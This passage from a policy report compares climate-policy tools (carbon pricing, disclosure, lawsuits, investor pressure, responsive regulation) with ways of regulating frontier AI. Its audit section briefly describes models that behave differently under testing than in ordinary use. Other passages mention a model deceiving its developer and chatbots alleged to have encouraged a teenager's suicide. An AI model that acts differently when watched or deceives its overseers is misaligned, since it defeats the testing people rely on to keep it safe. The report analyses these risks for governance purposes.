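| Google, 2025 | 15.1 million tonnes | 2.8 million tonnes |
| Microsoft, fiscal 2025 | 12.0 million tonnes | 2.7 million tonnes |
| Meta, 2024 | 6.0 million tonnes | 1,358 tonnes |

The Google figures come from its parent company, Alphabet, and the Meta figures from Meta's *2025 Independent Accountants' Review Report* (2025). All three companies publish both numbers but use the smaller one to measure progress towards their goals. With location-based figures, Google's total for 2025 would be about 26.8 million tonnes instead of 14.5 million.

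In February 2025 Microsoft stopped buying short-term certificates, which had lowered its reported emissions without necessarily adding clean power to the grid, according to Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft struggles to fulfill its 2030 sustainability promise amid carbon-heavy AI expansions* (2026). Its market-based emissions from electricity then rose more than tenfold, while the location-based figure rose only 21 percent. Without the jump in the market-based figure, Microsoft's total emissions would have risen about 10 percent that year instead of 25 percent. Amazon's emissions rose 16 percent, so comparing only the headline totals makes Microsoft look worse, though much of the difference came from its stricter accounting.

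### Matching by the year and by the hour

Amazon and Meta say they match all their electricity use with renewable energy, but they do so over a whole year. Solar power generated on a June afternoon can therefore count toward electricity used on a December night.

A data centre that uses 10 megawatt-hours every hour uses 240 a day. If its owner buys the output of a solar farm that produces 30 megawatt-hours in each of eight sunny hours, also 240 a day, the purchase matches 100 percent of the data centre's use over the day or the year. Hour by hour, though, the solar farm covers that use for only eight hours out of 24, or 33 percent of the total. For the other 16 hours, the data centre runs on whatever the grid supplies.

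Google and Microsoft set the harder goal of matching their electricity use every hour with carbon-free power from the same regional grids by 2030. Google does this about two-thirds of the time, according to EnergyNow (2026). In May 2026, Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft in Talks to Ax Energy Pledge Amid Data Center Boom* (2026) reported that Microsoft was considering delaying or abandoning its hourly target.

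Hourly matching isn't always the best way to cut emissions. A new solar farm on a grid that runs mostly on coal may prevent more pollution than one next to a data centre in a region with plenty of clean power. Amazon and Meta helped found a group that makes this argument, which is reasonable but also suits companies that build data centres where clean power is scarce. Amazon says it tries to buy renewable electricity on the grids where it uses power, but may buy certificates from elsewhere when it can't.

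### What the companies have done

The companies have spent heavily on clean power. Microsoft has signed contracts for 40 gigawatts of renewable energy since 2020, 19 of which are running, according to Microsoft's *A milestone achievement in our journey to carbon negative*. Amazon has invested in 42 gigawatts of carbon-free projects, some still under construction, and in small nuclear reactors. Google contracted a record 12 gigawatts in 2025 and bought a renewable energy developer for $4.75 billion, according to S&P Global's *Google's search for power sustainability is yielding results, but AI slows progress* (2026). Many of these projects might never have found a buyer without the pledges.

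Google estimates that its efforts avoided 58 million tonnes of emissions in 2025 and that its footprint would have been five times larger without them. The comparison is generous, because Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) also counts savings from normal operations. A company that spends billions on electricity would look for more efficient chips even if it did not care about the climate.

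AI has also become much more efficient. Google estimated in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini model used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year before. Amazon says its newest AI chip produces over five times as much output from the same power as the previous one. But total energy use still doubles if each question takes a tenth of the energy and people ask twenty times as many. Google's electricity use rose 37 percent in 2025, to about 3.5 times its 2019 level, according to Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026).

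### Whether AI will cut more emissions than it causes

Technology companies often answer criticism of their emissions by pointing to what AI can do for the climate. Google estimates that nine of its products helped other people and organisations cut 41 million tonnes of emissions in 2025, nearly three times its own total. The ratio is about 1.5 if Google's own emissions are counted by the location-based method.

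The nine products include Nest thermostats, driverless taxis and a Google Maps feature that suggests fuel-saving routes. None is a chatbot, so their savings aren't evidence that the new data centres for chatbots are worth their emissions. Google also has to guess what people would have done without the products, because a driver who would have taken the fuel-saving route anyway has saved nothing because of Google.

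Wider forecasts depend on similar guesses. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that widespread use of existing AI tools, for example to run power grids and factories more efficiently, could cut energy-related emissions by about 5 percent in 2035, more than it expected data centres to emit. But the agency also warned that such widespread use was not guaranteed, and that people might respond to cheaper energy services by using more of them. Schön, Hoffmann and Becker (2025) raise the same concern in *The Systemic Environmental Risks of Artificial Intelligence* and recommend that independent checks replace companies' own reporting.

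In February 2026 the energy analyst Ketan Joshi published a review of 154 claims about AI's climate benefits. Only about a quarter cited published academic research, and more than a third cited no evidence. Environmental groups commissioned the review, but anyone can check its sources. The benefits Joshi found came mainly from older and smaller kinds of AI. So some AI probably reduces emissions, but the companies haven't shown that the systems behind their recent growth do.

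### Companies without a comparable record

Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI are harder to judge because, by the end of 2025, none had published a yearly account of its emissions like those of the four larger companies. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in June 2025 that an average ChatGPT question used about 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain the calculation. In 2024 Anthropic said it aimed to have net zero climate impact each year by buying carbon credits, but it did not publish the size of its footprint. That omission is more serious because such credits have a poor record.

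Anthropic and OpenAI rent much of their computing, so part of their emissions appears in the accounts of suppliers such as Amazon. A California law should make them disclose more. Companies that do business in the state and have over $1 billion in revenue must report emissions from their operations and electricity starting in 2026, and those of their suppliers and customers starting in 2027.

xAI's best-known environmental dispute concerns local air pollution. In 2024 it opened a huge data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and powered it partly with gas turbines brought in on trailers, because the grid could not supply enough electricity in time. The turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which help form smog, and the nearby neighbourhoods already had poor air. xAI had no air permits for them. The county health department said that temporary turbines didn't need permits if they stayed for less than a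 year.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal advocacy group, disagreed. In spring 2025 it published aerial images of 35 turbines at the site, but xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The county granted a permit for those 15 in July 2025, about a year after the first turbines started running. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency made clear that large turbines of this kind need permits even when they are portable. By then xAI was also running turbines just across the state line in Mississippi.

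xAI had not promised to avoid gas, so it broke no pledge. But the case is closer to AI safety regulation than the net-zero targets are, because it involved a legal requirement that could have delayed the training of a new model. xAI relied on a disputed exemption and started the turbines first.

### From climate to safety

AI companies' climate record is a better guide to whether they will keep safety promises that protect strangers, such as a promise to keep models from helping to build weapons, than to whether they will keep those that protect customers. Emissions are a side effect of the companies' business, while safety affects the product itself, but customers care mainly about the safety that protects them.

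Climate pledges were in one way easier to keep than safety pledges, because a company can meet a net-zero target and still grow if it can find and pay for enough clean power and carbon removal. A promise to hold back a dangerous model may leave it with nothing new to sell. But climate pledges also depend on other companies. Meta can't make a utility connect a wind farm sooner, while an AI company can decide how long to test a model. Slow grid connections are therefore a valid excuse for some of the failure on climate, but a company that skipped a safety test would have no similar excuse.

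The record also contains little about Anthropic and OpenAI, the two companies that have been most vocal in asking for safety rules. Among the other four, Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice and was the first to question its own climate deadline, but one company is too few to establish a pattern.

The climate record is more useful for showing how a company retreats from a pledge. Like BP, Meta kept its target while its business moved in the other direction, then said that circumstances had changed. The retreat was visible in Meta's investments before the company acknowledged it. In March 2026, eight months before Meta said it was reconsidering the 2030 date, the Senate Environment and Public Works Committee's *Letter to Meta* criticised gas plants for its data centres in Ohio and Texas. *Meta rethinks climate goal as AI emissions soar 45%* (Harder, 2026) describes a further plan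 by a Louisiana utility to build more than 5,200 megawatts of gas power for the company. Such plants usually run for decades, so Meta almost certainly expected to need them after 2030.

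## Which instruments changed corporate conduct, and whether they carry over to AI

Meta can reconsider its climate deadline because no law obliges it to meet one. Under Europe's carbon pricing system, by contrast, a steelworks that emits more carbon dioxide than its permits cover must pay a fine of at least €100 for each excess tonne and still obtain the missing permits. Governments, campaigners and investors have also tried to change companies' conduct through disclosure rules, lawsuits, shareholder votes and subsidies. Carbon pricing has the best evidence behind it but is the hardest of these instruments to apply to dangerous AI.

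### Carbon pricing

The EU Emissions Trading System (ETS) began in 2005 and covers power stations, heavy industry and some flights and ships. The EU caps their combined emissions and issues allowances for that amount, each covering one tonne of carbon dioxide. Companies buy about 57 percent of the allowances at auction and get the rest free, according to *Q&A* (Dwyer, 2026), a guide from the news site Carbon Brief. A company with too few allowances can buy more from one with spares.

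Suppose two factories each emit 100,000 tonnes a year and each receive 80,000 free allowances. Factory A can cut its emissions for €30 a tonne and factory B for €150. An allowance costs €80, close to the July 2026 price in OPIS's *EU ETS Proposal Softens Carbon Cap Cuts*.

| | Without trading | With trading |
|---|---|---|
| Factory A cuts | 20,000 tonnes for €0.6 million | 40,000 tonnes for €1.2 million |
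| Factory B cuts | 20,000 tonnes for €3 million | Nothing |
| B pays A for 20,000 allowances | – | €1.6 million |
| Result for A | Loses €0.6 million | Gains €0.4 million |
| Result for B | Loses €3 million | Loses €1.6 million |
| Total emissions | 160,000 tonnes | 160,000 tonnes |

Trading achieves the same cut for a third of the cost, and both factories prefer it. The government doesn't need to know which factory can cut emissions more cheaply, because the price leads the factories to work that out themselves.

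To measure the effect of the EU Emissions Trading System (ETS), researchers have to estimate what companies would have emitted without it. *The European Union Emissions Trading System reduced CO2 emissions despite low prices* (Bayer and Aklin, 2020) bases its estimate on economic growth and on emissions from parts of the economy that the ETS didn't cover. From 2008 to 2016, the covered industries emitted 11.5 percent less than the estimate, with an uncertainty range of 5.4 to 16.9 percent. The reduction was about 1.2 billion tonnes of CO2, or 3.8 percent of the EU's total emissions.

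The result was surprising because allowances cost only about €5 for much of that time. Bayer and Aklin think companies acted because they expected the EU to make pollution expensive later. A company choosing a furnace that will last twenty years has to consider the carbon price in ten years as well as today's.

*Does Pricing Carbon Mitigate Climate Change?* (Colmer, Martin and colleagues, 2024) compared French manufacturers in the ETS with similar ones outside it. It found that the ETS cut manufacturers' emissions, relative to the comparison group, by 14 percent in its first three years and 16 percent in the next five, with no detectable loss of output or jobs. The companies had invested in cleaner equipment, and the study found no sign that they had moved dirty production abroad. Evidence from elsewhere is less consistent. One study of Lithuania found no fall in emissions, and studies of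 Germany and Britain have produced conflicting results.

The effect seems to have grown as the rules became stricter. *The effect of the EU Emission Trading Scheme on emissions* (Bogachev and Venmans, 2026) estimates that the system cut industrial emissions by about 12 percent in 2008–2012, 18 percent in 2013–2020 and 41 percent in 2021–2023. The price of an allowance rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021. The 41 percent estimate comes mainly from small plants in four countries, so it may not apply to all European industry. Those countries also tightened their policies for plants outside the ETS after 2015, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Carbon Cap Management, an investment firm that specialises in carbon markets, helped fund the research.

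Opposition grew once the price began to hurt industry. In March 2026 ten governments called the ETS an "existential risk" to important industries, and Italy had already asked the EU to suspend it. In July the European Commission proposed lowering the cap by 3.7 percent a year from 2031 and by 1.7 percent from 2036, instead of the agreed 4.4 percent. Companies would also receive free allowances until 2038, four years longer than planned. WWF, an environmental group, estimated that the changes would add 2 billion tonnes of emissions. A leaked compromise in November contained further concessions to industry, according to Euronews' *EU climate ambitions under threat as carbon market reform is softened* (2026). If Bayer and Aklin are right about expectations, a weaker cap in the 2030s will also discourage investment now.

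No government yet charges AI companies for the risk of a catastrophe. The closest proposals, such as Amodei's speed limit, would restrict companies directly. Carbon permits can be traded because a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from. Permits for dangerous AI would be hard to trade, since making one model safer does not offset the danger from another. The ETS also lets a company emit as much as it is willing to pay for, and few people would want a company to be able to buy the right to run a model that might escape its control.

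A government could more easily tax or ration the computing power used in training, but a fixed limit would become less strict as training methods improved. If the computing needed for a given level of ability halved each year, then after three years a limit of 10²⁶ operations would allow a model as capable as one that originally needed eight times as many. A tax on computing would also charge careful and reckless developers the same rate.

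### Disclosure laws

Making companies publish their emissions has a smaller effect than making them pay for them, but several studies have found that it does reduce emissions. In 2013, Britain began requiring listed companies to report greenhouse gas emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger, Reichelstein and colleagues, 2021) estimated that the companies then cut emissions by about 8 percent compared with similar European firms. The ETS register already contained figures for each of their plants, but the new rule put each company's total in front of its shareholders.

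Large American facilities have had to report their emissions to the EPA since 2010. *Greenhouse Gas Disclosure and Emissions Benchmarking* (Tomar, 2023) found that these facilities cut emissions by 7.9 percent after the agency began publishing the figures, partly because managers could compare their plants with those of competitors. *The Real Effects of Mandatory CSR Disclosure on Emissions* (Yang, Muller and Liang, 2021) found that emission rates at reporting power plants fell by 7 percent. But owners who also had plants too small to report shifted some of their emissions to those plants.

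Both the United States and the EU have since retreated from mandatory disclosure. In March 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) stopped defending in court its rule on climate disclosure by listed companies. In September the EPA proposed ending emissions reporting for most of the facilities required to report. In December the EU agreed to limit its sustainability reporting law to companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover, exempting most of the companies the law was meant to cover.

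Disclosure rules for AI have been moving in the opposite direction.

| | Who must disclose | What the law adds to published safety frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Reports of critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
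| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of frontier models | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act, duties since August 2025 | Developers of general-purpose models, with extra duties generally starting at 10²⁵ operations | Duties to test models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents |

The EU law goes beyond disclosure by requiring developers of the most powerful models to reduce the risks they find. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Much of the information goes to the Commission rather than the public, so the law relies more on enforcement by officials and less on public embarrassment.

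The American laws may change conduct less than emissions reporting did. A plant manager can compare emissions with a competitor's in tonnes, but each AI company's framework uses its own definitions and limits. Companies could also do what the power plant owners did and move risky work to where reporting is weaker, for example by using a powerful model internally for months before releasing it. To address this, SB 53 requires large developers to send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the public doesn't automatically see those summaries.

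### Lawsuits

A lawsuit can make a company pay for harm that no regulator has stopped. In the most ambitious climate case so far, a Dutch court ordered Shell in May 2021 to cut its net emissions, including those from the fuel it sells, to 45 percent below their 2019 level by 2030. An appeal court overturned the order in November 2024. It agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions but found no scientific basis for applying a particular percentage to one company. Milieudefensie, the environmental group that brought the case, appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court in February 2025.

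American cities and states that sue over climate change have mostly asked for money. Boulder, Colorado, and the surrounding county sued ExxonMobil and Suncor in 2018 over the local costs of climate change, and the case still hasn't reached trial. On October 5, 2026, the US Supreme Court heard the companies' argument that only federal law can apply to emissions that cross state borders. Drugmand (2026) reported in *Big Oil And Boulder, Colorado Face Off At US Supreme Court* that several justices doubted the broadest version of that argument. Justice Elena Kagan asked where the Constitution contained such a rule, and Chief Justice John Roberts noted that people can often sue in their own state over harm that began elsewhere. Justice Brett Kavanaugh was more sympathetic to the companies and referred to earlier decisions limiting states' role in disputes over pollution from other states.

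Boulder's lawyer said the case was about deception, not emissions. That could matter because states can usually punish deception even when federal law governs the pollution. The companies argued that the federal Clean Air Act overrides Boulder's claims, although the EPA recently gave up its claim to authority over greenhouse gases. If the companies win, Boulder could lose its state claims without gaining any federal protection.

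The court could also decide that it is too early to rule, which would let the case continue in Colorado. A decision is months away, according to KSUT's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026). More than two dozen similar cases may depend on the decision, Kusnetz (2026) reported in *Supreme Court Weighs Landmark Climate Deception Case Against Oil Companies*.

Climate lawsuits can lower a company's share price even before they are decided. *Impacts of climate litigation on firm value* (Sato, Gostlow, Higham and colleagues, 2024) covers 108 climate cases in the United States and Europe. A new case or an unfavourable ruling reduced the company's share price by an average of 0.41 percent relative to its expected level. For a company worth $500 billion, that is about $2 billion. The study doesn't show whether companies then cut their emissions.

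People who sue AI companies can often connect the harm to a particular product more easily than climate plaintiffs can. Boulder has to link floods and wildfires to two companies' share of the world's emissions. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, had records of his conversations with ChatGPT when they sued OpenAI in August 2025. They said the chatbot had encouraged him and helped him plan his death. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

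Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following long conversations with one of its chatbots. In May 2025 a federal judge let most of the case proceed and declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the Constitution. The company barred under-18s from open-ended conversations with its chatbots that November and agreed to settle in January 2026. Legislators and regulators were also pressing AI companies to protect children, so the lawsuits probably deserve only part of the credit for these changes.

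The largest settlement concerns copyright. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, for downloading pirated copies, and to destroy the files. The payment was nearly a third of the company's annualized revenue at the time, about $5 billion. At the $65 billion rate that anonymous sources reported a year later, the same payment would be about eight days' revenue, so a fixed penalty quickly becomes a weaker deterrent for a company growing this fast.

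The law on liability for harm caused by AI is still unsettled. SB 53 lets California's attorney general seek penalties but doesn't let injured people sue under it, so they have to rely on older laws about negligence and defective products. In the EU, a revised directive will treat software, including AI, as a product from December 9, 2026, so people injured by a defective AI system will not have to prove that its developer was careless.

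Insurance could turn the threat of lawsuits into something closer to a carbon price. If an insurer thinks a developer has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $10 billion in damage, it has to charge at least $10 million a year. A safeguard that halves the risk then saves the developer $5 million a year. *AI Governance through Markets* (Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) gives the example of American property owners who installed new roofs when insurers charged more for risky buildings. But insurers know very little about AI catastrophes compared with what they know about roofs. Many businesses also depend on the same few models, so one fault could produce claims from many of them at once. Lawsuits and insurance also lose much of their effect when the possible harm exceeds what a company could pay.

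### Pressure from investors

In May 2021 Engine No. 1, a small investment fund that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, persuaded other shareholders to elect three of its candidates to the company's 12-member board. The fund argued that ExxonMobil was wasting money and had no sound plan for a world that used less oil. BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, the three largest American fund managers, each supported at least some of the candidates.

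In January 2022 ExxonMobil announced a goal of net-zero emissions from its own operations by 2050. But its oil and gas production rose from about 3.7 million barrels a day in 2021 to 4.7 million in 2025, partly because it bought another producer. In December 2025 it cut its planned spending on low-carbon projects by about a third. The campaign changed who sat on the board and probably made ExxonMobil more careful with money, but it did not stop the company from expanding its oil and gas business when prices recovered.

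A similar campaign would be even harder at most leading AI companies. Mark Zuckerberg controls about 61 percent of the votes at Meta, so a proposal that every other shareholder supported would get only about 39 percent. Google's founders together control a majority of the votes at its parent company. A nonprofit foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, and a trust can choose most of Anthropic's board. Both arrangements are supposed to protect the companies' missions from investors, but they also protect managers from investors who want more caution.

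Investors may also push the other way. When OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, Microsoft and other investors pressed for his return, as did nearly all the staff, and he was back within five days.

Investors can still act before they buy. Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe how an investor might value a risky AI project:

risk-adjusted value = expected return − (aversion to risk × standard deviation of returns)

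The standard deviation measures how widely the possible returns vary. Suppose a project should earn $100 million on average, with a standard deviation of $150 million, and the investor's aversion to risk is 0.4. The project is worth $40 million to that investor ($100 million minus 0.4 times $150 million). If an audit shows that good safeguards reduce the standard deviation to $100 million, the value rises to $60 million. Disclosure can therefore make a careful company more attractive to investors. But the formula includes harm to strangers only if the company expects to pay for it.

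Dan Firger, a climate finance adviser, draws a more optimistic lesson in ImpactAlpha's *Responsible AI should be a top priority for impact investors*. He notes that the Omidyar Network, the Ford Foundation and the Nathan Cummings Foundation have invested in Anthropic, and suggests such investments can give cautious investors a say in how AI companies govern themselves. He wants investors to present AI safety as a financial issue, because a political backlash weakened climate investing after its aims had spread well beyond financial risk. He concedes that investors have no accepted measure of AI risk comparable to greenhouse gas emissions. Firger's firm advises investors on these questions, so it would gain from the work he recommends.

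### Creating businesses that want the policy

*Winning coalitions for climate policy* (Meckling, Kelsey, Biber and Zysman, 2015) proposed that governments overcome powerful companies' resistance to carbon prices by introducing benefits first. A government can subsidise wind and solar power, or require utilities to buy it, until wind and solar companies are large enough to lobby. Those companies will then support a carbon price because it makes their competitors' fuel more expensive. Most places that had a carbon price had supported renewable energy first, which fits this theory, although governments that care about the climate might do both anyway.

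The United States has since put this to a severe test. In August 2022 Congress approved generous tax credits for clean power, electric cars and factories that make batteries and solar panels. Most of the new investment went to districts with Republican representatives, and in March 2025, 21 House Republicans asked their leaders to protect the credits. But that July nearly all Republicans in Congress voted for a law that cut the credits back. It ended the credit for buying electric cars that September. To qualify, wind and solar projects had to begin construction within a year or, if they started later, be in use by the end of 2027.

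Supporters of clean energy did win some concessions. The Senate dropped a proposed new tax on wind and solar projects, and credits for nuclear power, large batteries and carbon capture lasted longer. The carbon capture credit, one of the most durable parts of the climate policy, was one that oil companies wanted, though they usually opposed such policy. Many of the new factories were still unfinished and had few workers to defend them. After three years, the new industries were too weak to outweigh party loyalty, though the theory may work over ten or twenty years.

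European experience is also mixed. Dwyer reports that dozens of investment organisations asked governments for a "robust and predictable" carbon market before the July proposal. The Commission still chose to weaken the system, though Italy didn't get the suspension it wanted. WindEurope, which represents the wind industry, criticised the proposal afterwards.

The AI equivalent would be companies that earn money from safety, such as auditors, security firms and makers of tools for monitoring models. They would have a reason to support a law that required their services. In September 2025 the British government announced an £11 million fund to help develop such an industry. Governments could also buy AI only from developers that pass outside tests, which would create demand for testing without a new subsidy.

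So far, public money has created more support for rapid AI growth than for safety. More than thirty American states give data centres tax breaks, and the builders, utilities and local officials who benefit have little reason to want a slowdown. A safety industry could also fail to make models safer. Auditors earn money from each audit whether or not it improves safety, so they may prefer frequent, easy audits to strict ones.

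### There is no tonne of danger

A factory owner can calculate carbon dioxide emissions from the amount and type of fuel burned, and inspectors can check the result against fuel bills. There is no comparable measure of the risk from an AI model, which depends on what the model can do, which safeguards it has, who uses it and whether it behaves the same way after testing. Two models trained with the same amount of computing power can therefore pose very different risks.

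Capability thresholds are based on measuring one part of this risk. To test whether a model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, researchers can give two groups of volunteers a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills and let only one group use the model. If 10 percent succeed without the model and 25 percent succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate by 15 percentage points. A government could require stronger safeguards when the increase exceeds a set threshold. But the result applies to one danger and one way of using the model, and a better prompt might make the model more helpful a month later.

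Audits can check whether safeguards work and whether a company follows its own rules. They are less useful for proving that something very rare won't happen. If a model fails in a fraction p of cases, the chance that n independent tests find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to about 5 percent when p is 3 ÷ n, which gives a convenient rule:

highest plausible failure rate = 3 ÷ number of tests without a failure

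If a model passes all of 300 tests, an auditor can be fairly confident that its failure rate is below 1 percent. To be as confident that the rate is below one in a million, the auditor would need to see it pass 3 million tests without a failure. The tests would also have to resemble real use, and the model would have to behave as it does when nobody is testing it.

Some models don't meet the last condition. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) compares frontier AI with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. The main obstacle to checking COMPAS is that its owner keeps the method secret, so a disclosure law could largely solve the problem. If a frontier model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use, even full access might not reveal the difference. Rost rated six systems of AI oversight and found that they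 generally came under more strain as the AI became more capable. But Rost did all the ratings alone, and the most capable models were also subject to the weakest rules, so either capability or weak rules could have caused the strain.

Incident reports record failures that happened outside testing. To compare companies, regulators also need to know how much people used each model.

| | Company A | Company B |
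|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported | 40 | 10 |
| Hours that its AI agents worked | 10 million | 1 million |
| Reported incidents per million hours | 4 | 10 |
| Share of incidents the company notices | 80 percent | 20 percent |
| Actual incidents per million hours | 5 | 50 |

A company whose agents are ten times safer than a competitor's could still report four times as many incidents if it looked for them more carefully. If a government punished companies for the number of incidents they reported, they would learn to look less carefully.

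California's definition of an incident is also narrow. It mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophes, though it includes a model deceiving its developer in a way that greatly increases the risk of catastrophe. A swarm of AI agents that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might not count. American medical device regulators collect a much wider range of reports, including reports of malfunctions that could have caused serious harm, and can act before anyone dies.

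A regulator can use these measures together to tell whether a model has crossed a specific limit, whether its safeguards have failed and whether its developer noticed. But the regulator can't add the measures up into a total that companies could trade.

### How well each instrument carries over

The ranking below is based more on how well each instrument fits the most serious risks from frontier AI than on how much it cut emissions.

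| Rank | Instrument | Result in climate policy | Main strength for AI | Main weakness for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disclosure, with audits and incident reports | Cuts of about 7 to 8 percent | Already law in several places | Companies' reports are hard to compare |
| 2 | Lawsuits | Lower share prices, little evidence of lower emissions | Victims can often identify the product | Arrive too late for a catastrophe |
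| 3 | Support for safety businesses | Helped create allies, but not enough to save most US credits | Needs no unit of danger | Takes years |
| 4 | Investor pressure | New directors at ExxonMobil, but more oil | Can reward companies before an accident | Founders and trusts control the votes |
| 5 | Pricing and trading | Cuts of roughly 10 percent, later perhaps much more | Works for the carbon emissions of data centres | One model's safety can't offset another's danger |

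Disclosure ranks first because the other instruments depend on it. If only the developer knows what went wrong, insurers can't set fair premiums, courts can't easily establish fault and investors can't favour the safer company. Lawsuits rank second because companies have already changed their chatbots after being sued, though other pressures may also have contributed. If the ranking considered only ordinary harms, such as pirated books or injuries to users, lawsuits might come first.

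The order of the middle two is less certain. A government can start paying for safety work this year without persuading any founder to give up control, but that spending may take a decade to create an industry with political influence. If Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares with real voting power, investors could influence the companies sooner.

Pricing would rank higher among these instruments if insurers learned to estimate the risk of catastrophe, since their premiums would charge each developer for the danger it created. Until then, a government that wants to stop a particular danger needs a limit that applies to every developer. Car makers must keep each model's exhaust within legal limits and cannot pay to exceed them, and a capability threshold for AI could work the same way. But many of the people who know how to set such a threshold and run the tests are employed by the AI companies.

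## How regulators can use industry's knowledge without being captured

A regulator of frontier AI has to learn from companies that may have reasons to mislead it. Companies will tell it only what the law requires if it treats them all as enemies, but the dishonest ones will take advantage if it trusts them all. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), the lawyer and economist Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite proposed a strategy for a regulator that doesn't know which companies are honest.

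### Persuasion backed by penalties

The regulator begins with persuasion. If the company cheats, the regulator escalates, for example from a warning letter to a fine, a criminal prosecution, the suspension of a licence and finally its permanent loss. When the company complies again, the regulator goes back to persuasion. Ayres and Braithwaite drew these steps as a pyramid because they expected regulators to settle most cases at the bottom.

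The strategy relies on the two sides meeting repeatedly. Suppose a safety rule costs a company these amounts each year:

| | Regulator persuades | Regulator punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company complies | $20 million | $40 million |
| Company cheats | $5 million | $60 million |

The regulator starts with persuasion and punishes for a year whenever the company cheated the year before. During a year of punishment, even a company that obeys the rules pays more, because inspectors check everything it does.

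A company that cheats once saves $15 million. The next year it pays $40 million instead of $20 million, even if it complies, so it ends up $5 million worse off. It will therefore comply from the start, as long as it cares about next year's costs at least three-quarters as much as this year's. But if the regulator catches only half of all violations, the expected extra cost falls to $10 million, which is less than the $15 million the company saves by cheating.

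The $60 million in the table depends on the regulator being willing to suspend the licence of a company that keeps cheating. Suppose everyone knows the regulator wouldn't do this, because hospitals and banks rely on the company's product. If the most it would impose is a $10 million fine, cheating in a year of punishment costs only $15 million. The company then cheats every year, because cheating always costs less than the $20 million it would spend on complying. The strict inspections fail too, because the company would have accepted them only to avoid something worse.

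Even an uncertain suspension can deter cheating. If the company sees a one-in-five chance of suspension each year, cheating under punishment costs an average of $24 million a year. By the fifth year, a cheating company would have paid $101 million on average, compared with $100 million for complying. But a company that looks only three years ahead would still cheat, and AI executives who expect their technology to transform the world soon may not look much further.

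Starting with persuasion also lets every company cheat once before it faces a penalty. That is reasonable for late paperwork but not for a violation that could let a dangerous model escape, so an AI regulator would have to start higher up the pyramid for the worst risks. There is little evidence from practice, and a study by Nielsen and Parker (2009) of companies investigated by Australia's competition regulator found only limited support for the theory.

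### A third party at the table

Ayres and Braithwaite recognised that the same conditions that help a regulator and a company cooperate also help the company capture the regulator. An official who deals with the same managers for years and can forgive honest mistakes can also excuse misconduct by managers who have become friends. Moving officials to new jobs every year would reduce this danger, but they would lose the knowledge and trust that make persuasion work.

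They proposed giving a public-interest group the right to see all the information the regulator has, take part in the regulator's negotiations with the company, and take the company to court under the same law. In a coal mine, for example, the group might be a trade union whose members could die if inspectors were too lenient.

In the example above, suppose the official acts on half of all violations and the group catches 60 percent of those the official lets pass. Together they catch 80 percent, which is enough to make cheating unprofitable.

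A company could also capture the public-interest group, or the group might prefer publicity to a sensible settlement. Ayres and Braithwaite would therefore let other groups compete for its place. Secrecy is a harder problem in AI, because some of what a regulator needs to see could help a thief copy a model or a terrorist build a weapon. The group would need security clearance and strict rules about what it could repeat.

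### Three ways to treat an industry

Governments have dealt with the fossil fuel, tobacco and chemical industries in very different ways. They let the fossil fuel industry take part in the United Nations climate talks. Kick Big Polluters Out, a coalition of campaign groups, counted more than 1,600 people with ties to fossil fuels at the November 2025 conference in Brazil, about one in 25 participants. It had counted 1,773 in 2024 and 2,456 in 2023. Some belonged to national delegations, which can give them access to meetings closed to observers.

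These counts measure access and are weak evidence of influence. At the 2023 conference, which had the most industry delegates, governments agreed for the first time to call for a transition away from fossil fuels. The main decision in 2025 did not mention fossil fuels. The talks work by consensus, so oil-exporting countries can block a decision without help from lobbyists. But the industry has offered little in return for its access. About fifty oil companies signed a voluntary charter in 2023 to reduce emissions from their own operations, but it did not cover the fuel they sell.

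Tobacco control takes the opposite approach. Article 5.3 of the World Health Organization's tobacco treaty, in force since 2005, requires governments to protect their tobacco policies from the industry's commercial interests. Under guidelines adopted in 2008, officials should meet tobacco companies only when strictly necessary to regulate them, make those meetings public where possible, and reject voluntary agreements as substitutes for binding rules.

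Many countries apply these guidelines only in part, which makes their effect hard to measure. A 2023 index of 90 countries, compiled by tobacco-control advocates, found that industry interference had worsened in more countries than it had improved. Hoffman and colleagues (2019) found no clear sign that the treaty as a whole sped up the worldwide fall in cigarette consumption. Neither result shows whether limiting the industry's involvement helped the countries that did so.

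Keeping regulators separate from industry suits tobacco because health officials need little from the companies. Doctors can measure the harm independently, and a government can tax cigarettes without knowing how to make them. AI regulators can't do without the companies, but they could still disclose their meetings with them and restrict officials' moves into industry. Birhane and colleagues give the example of Cédric O, a former French digital minister who became a shareholder in the AI company Mistral and an adviser to it.

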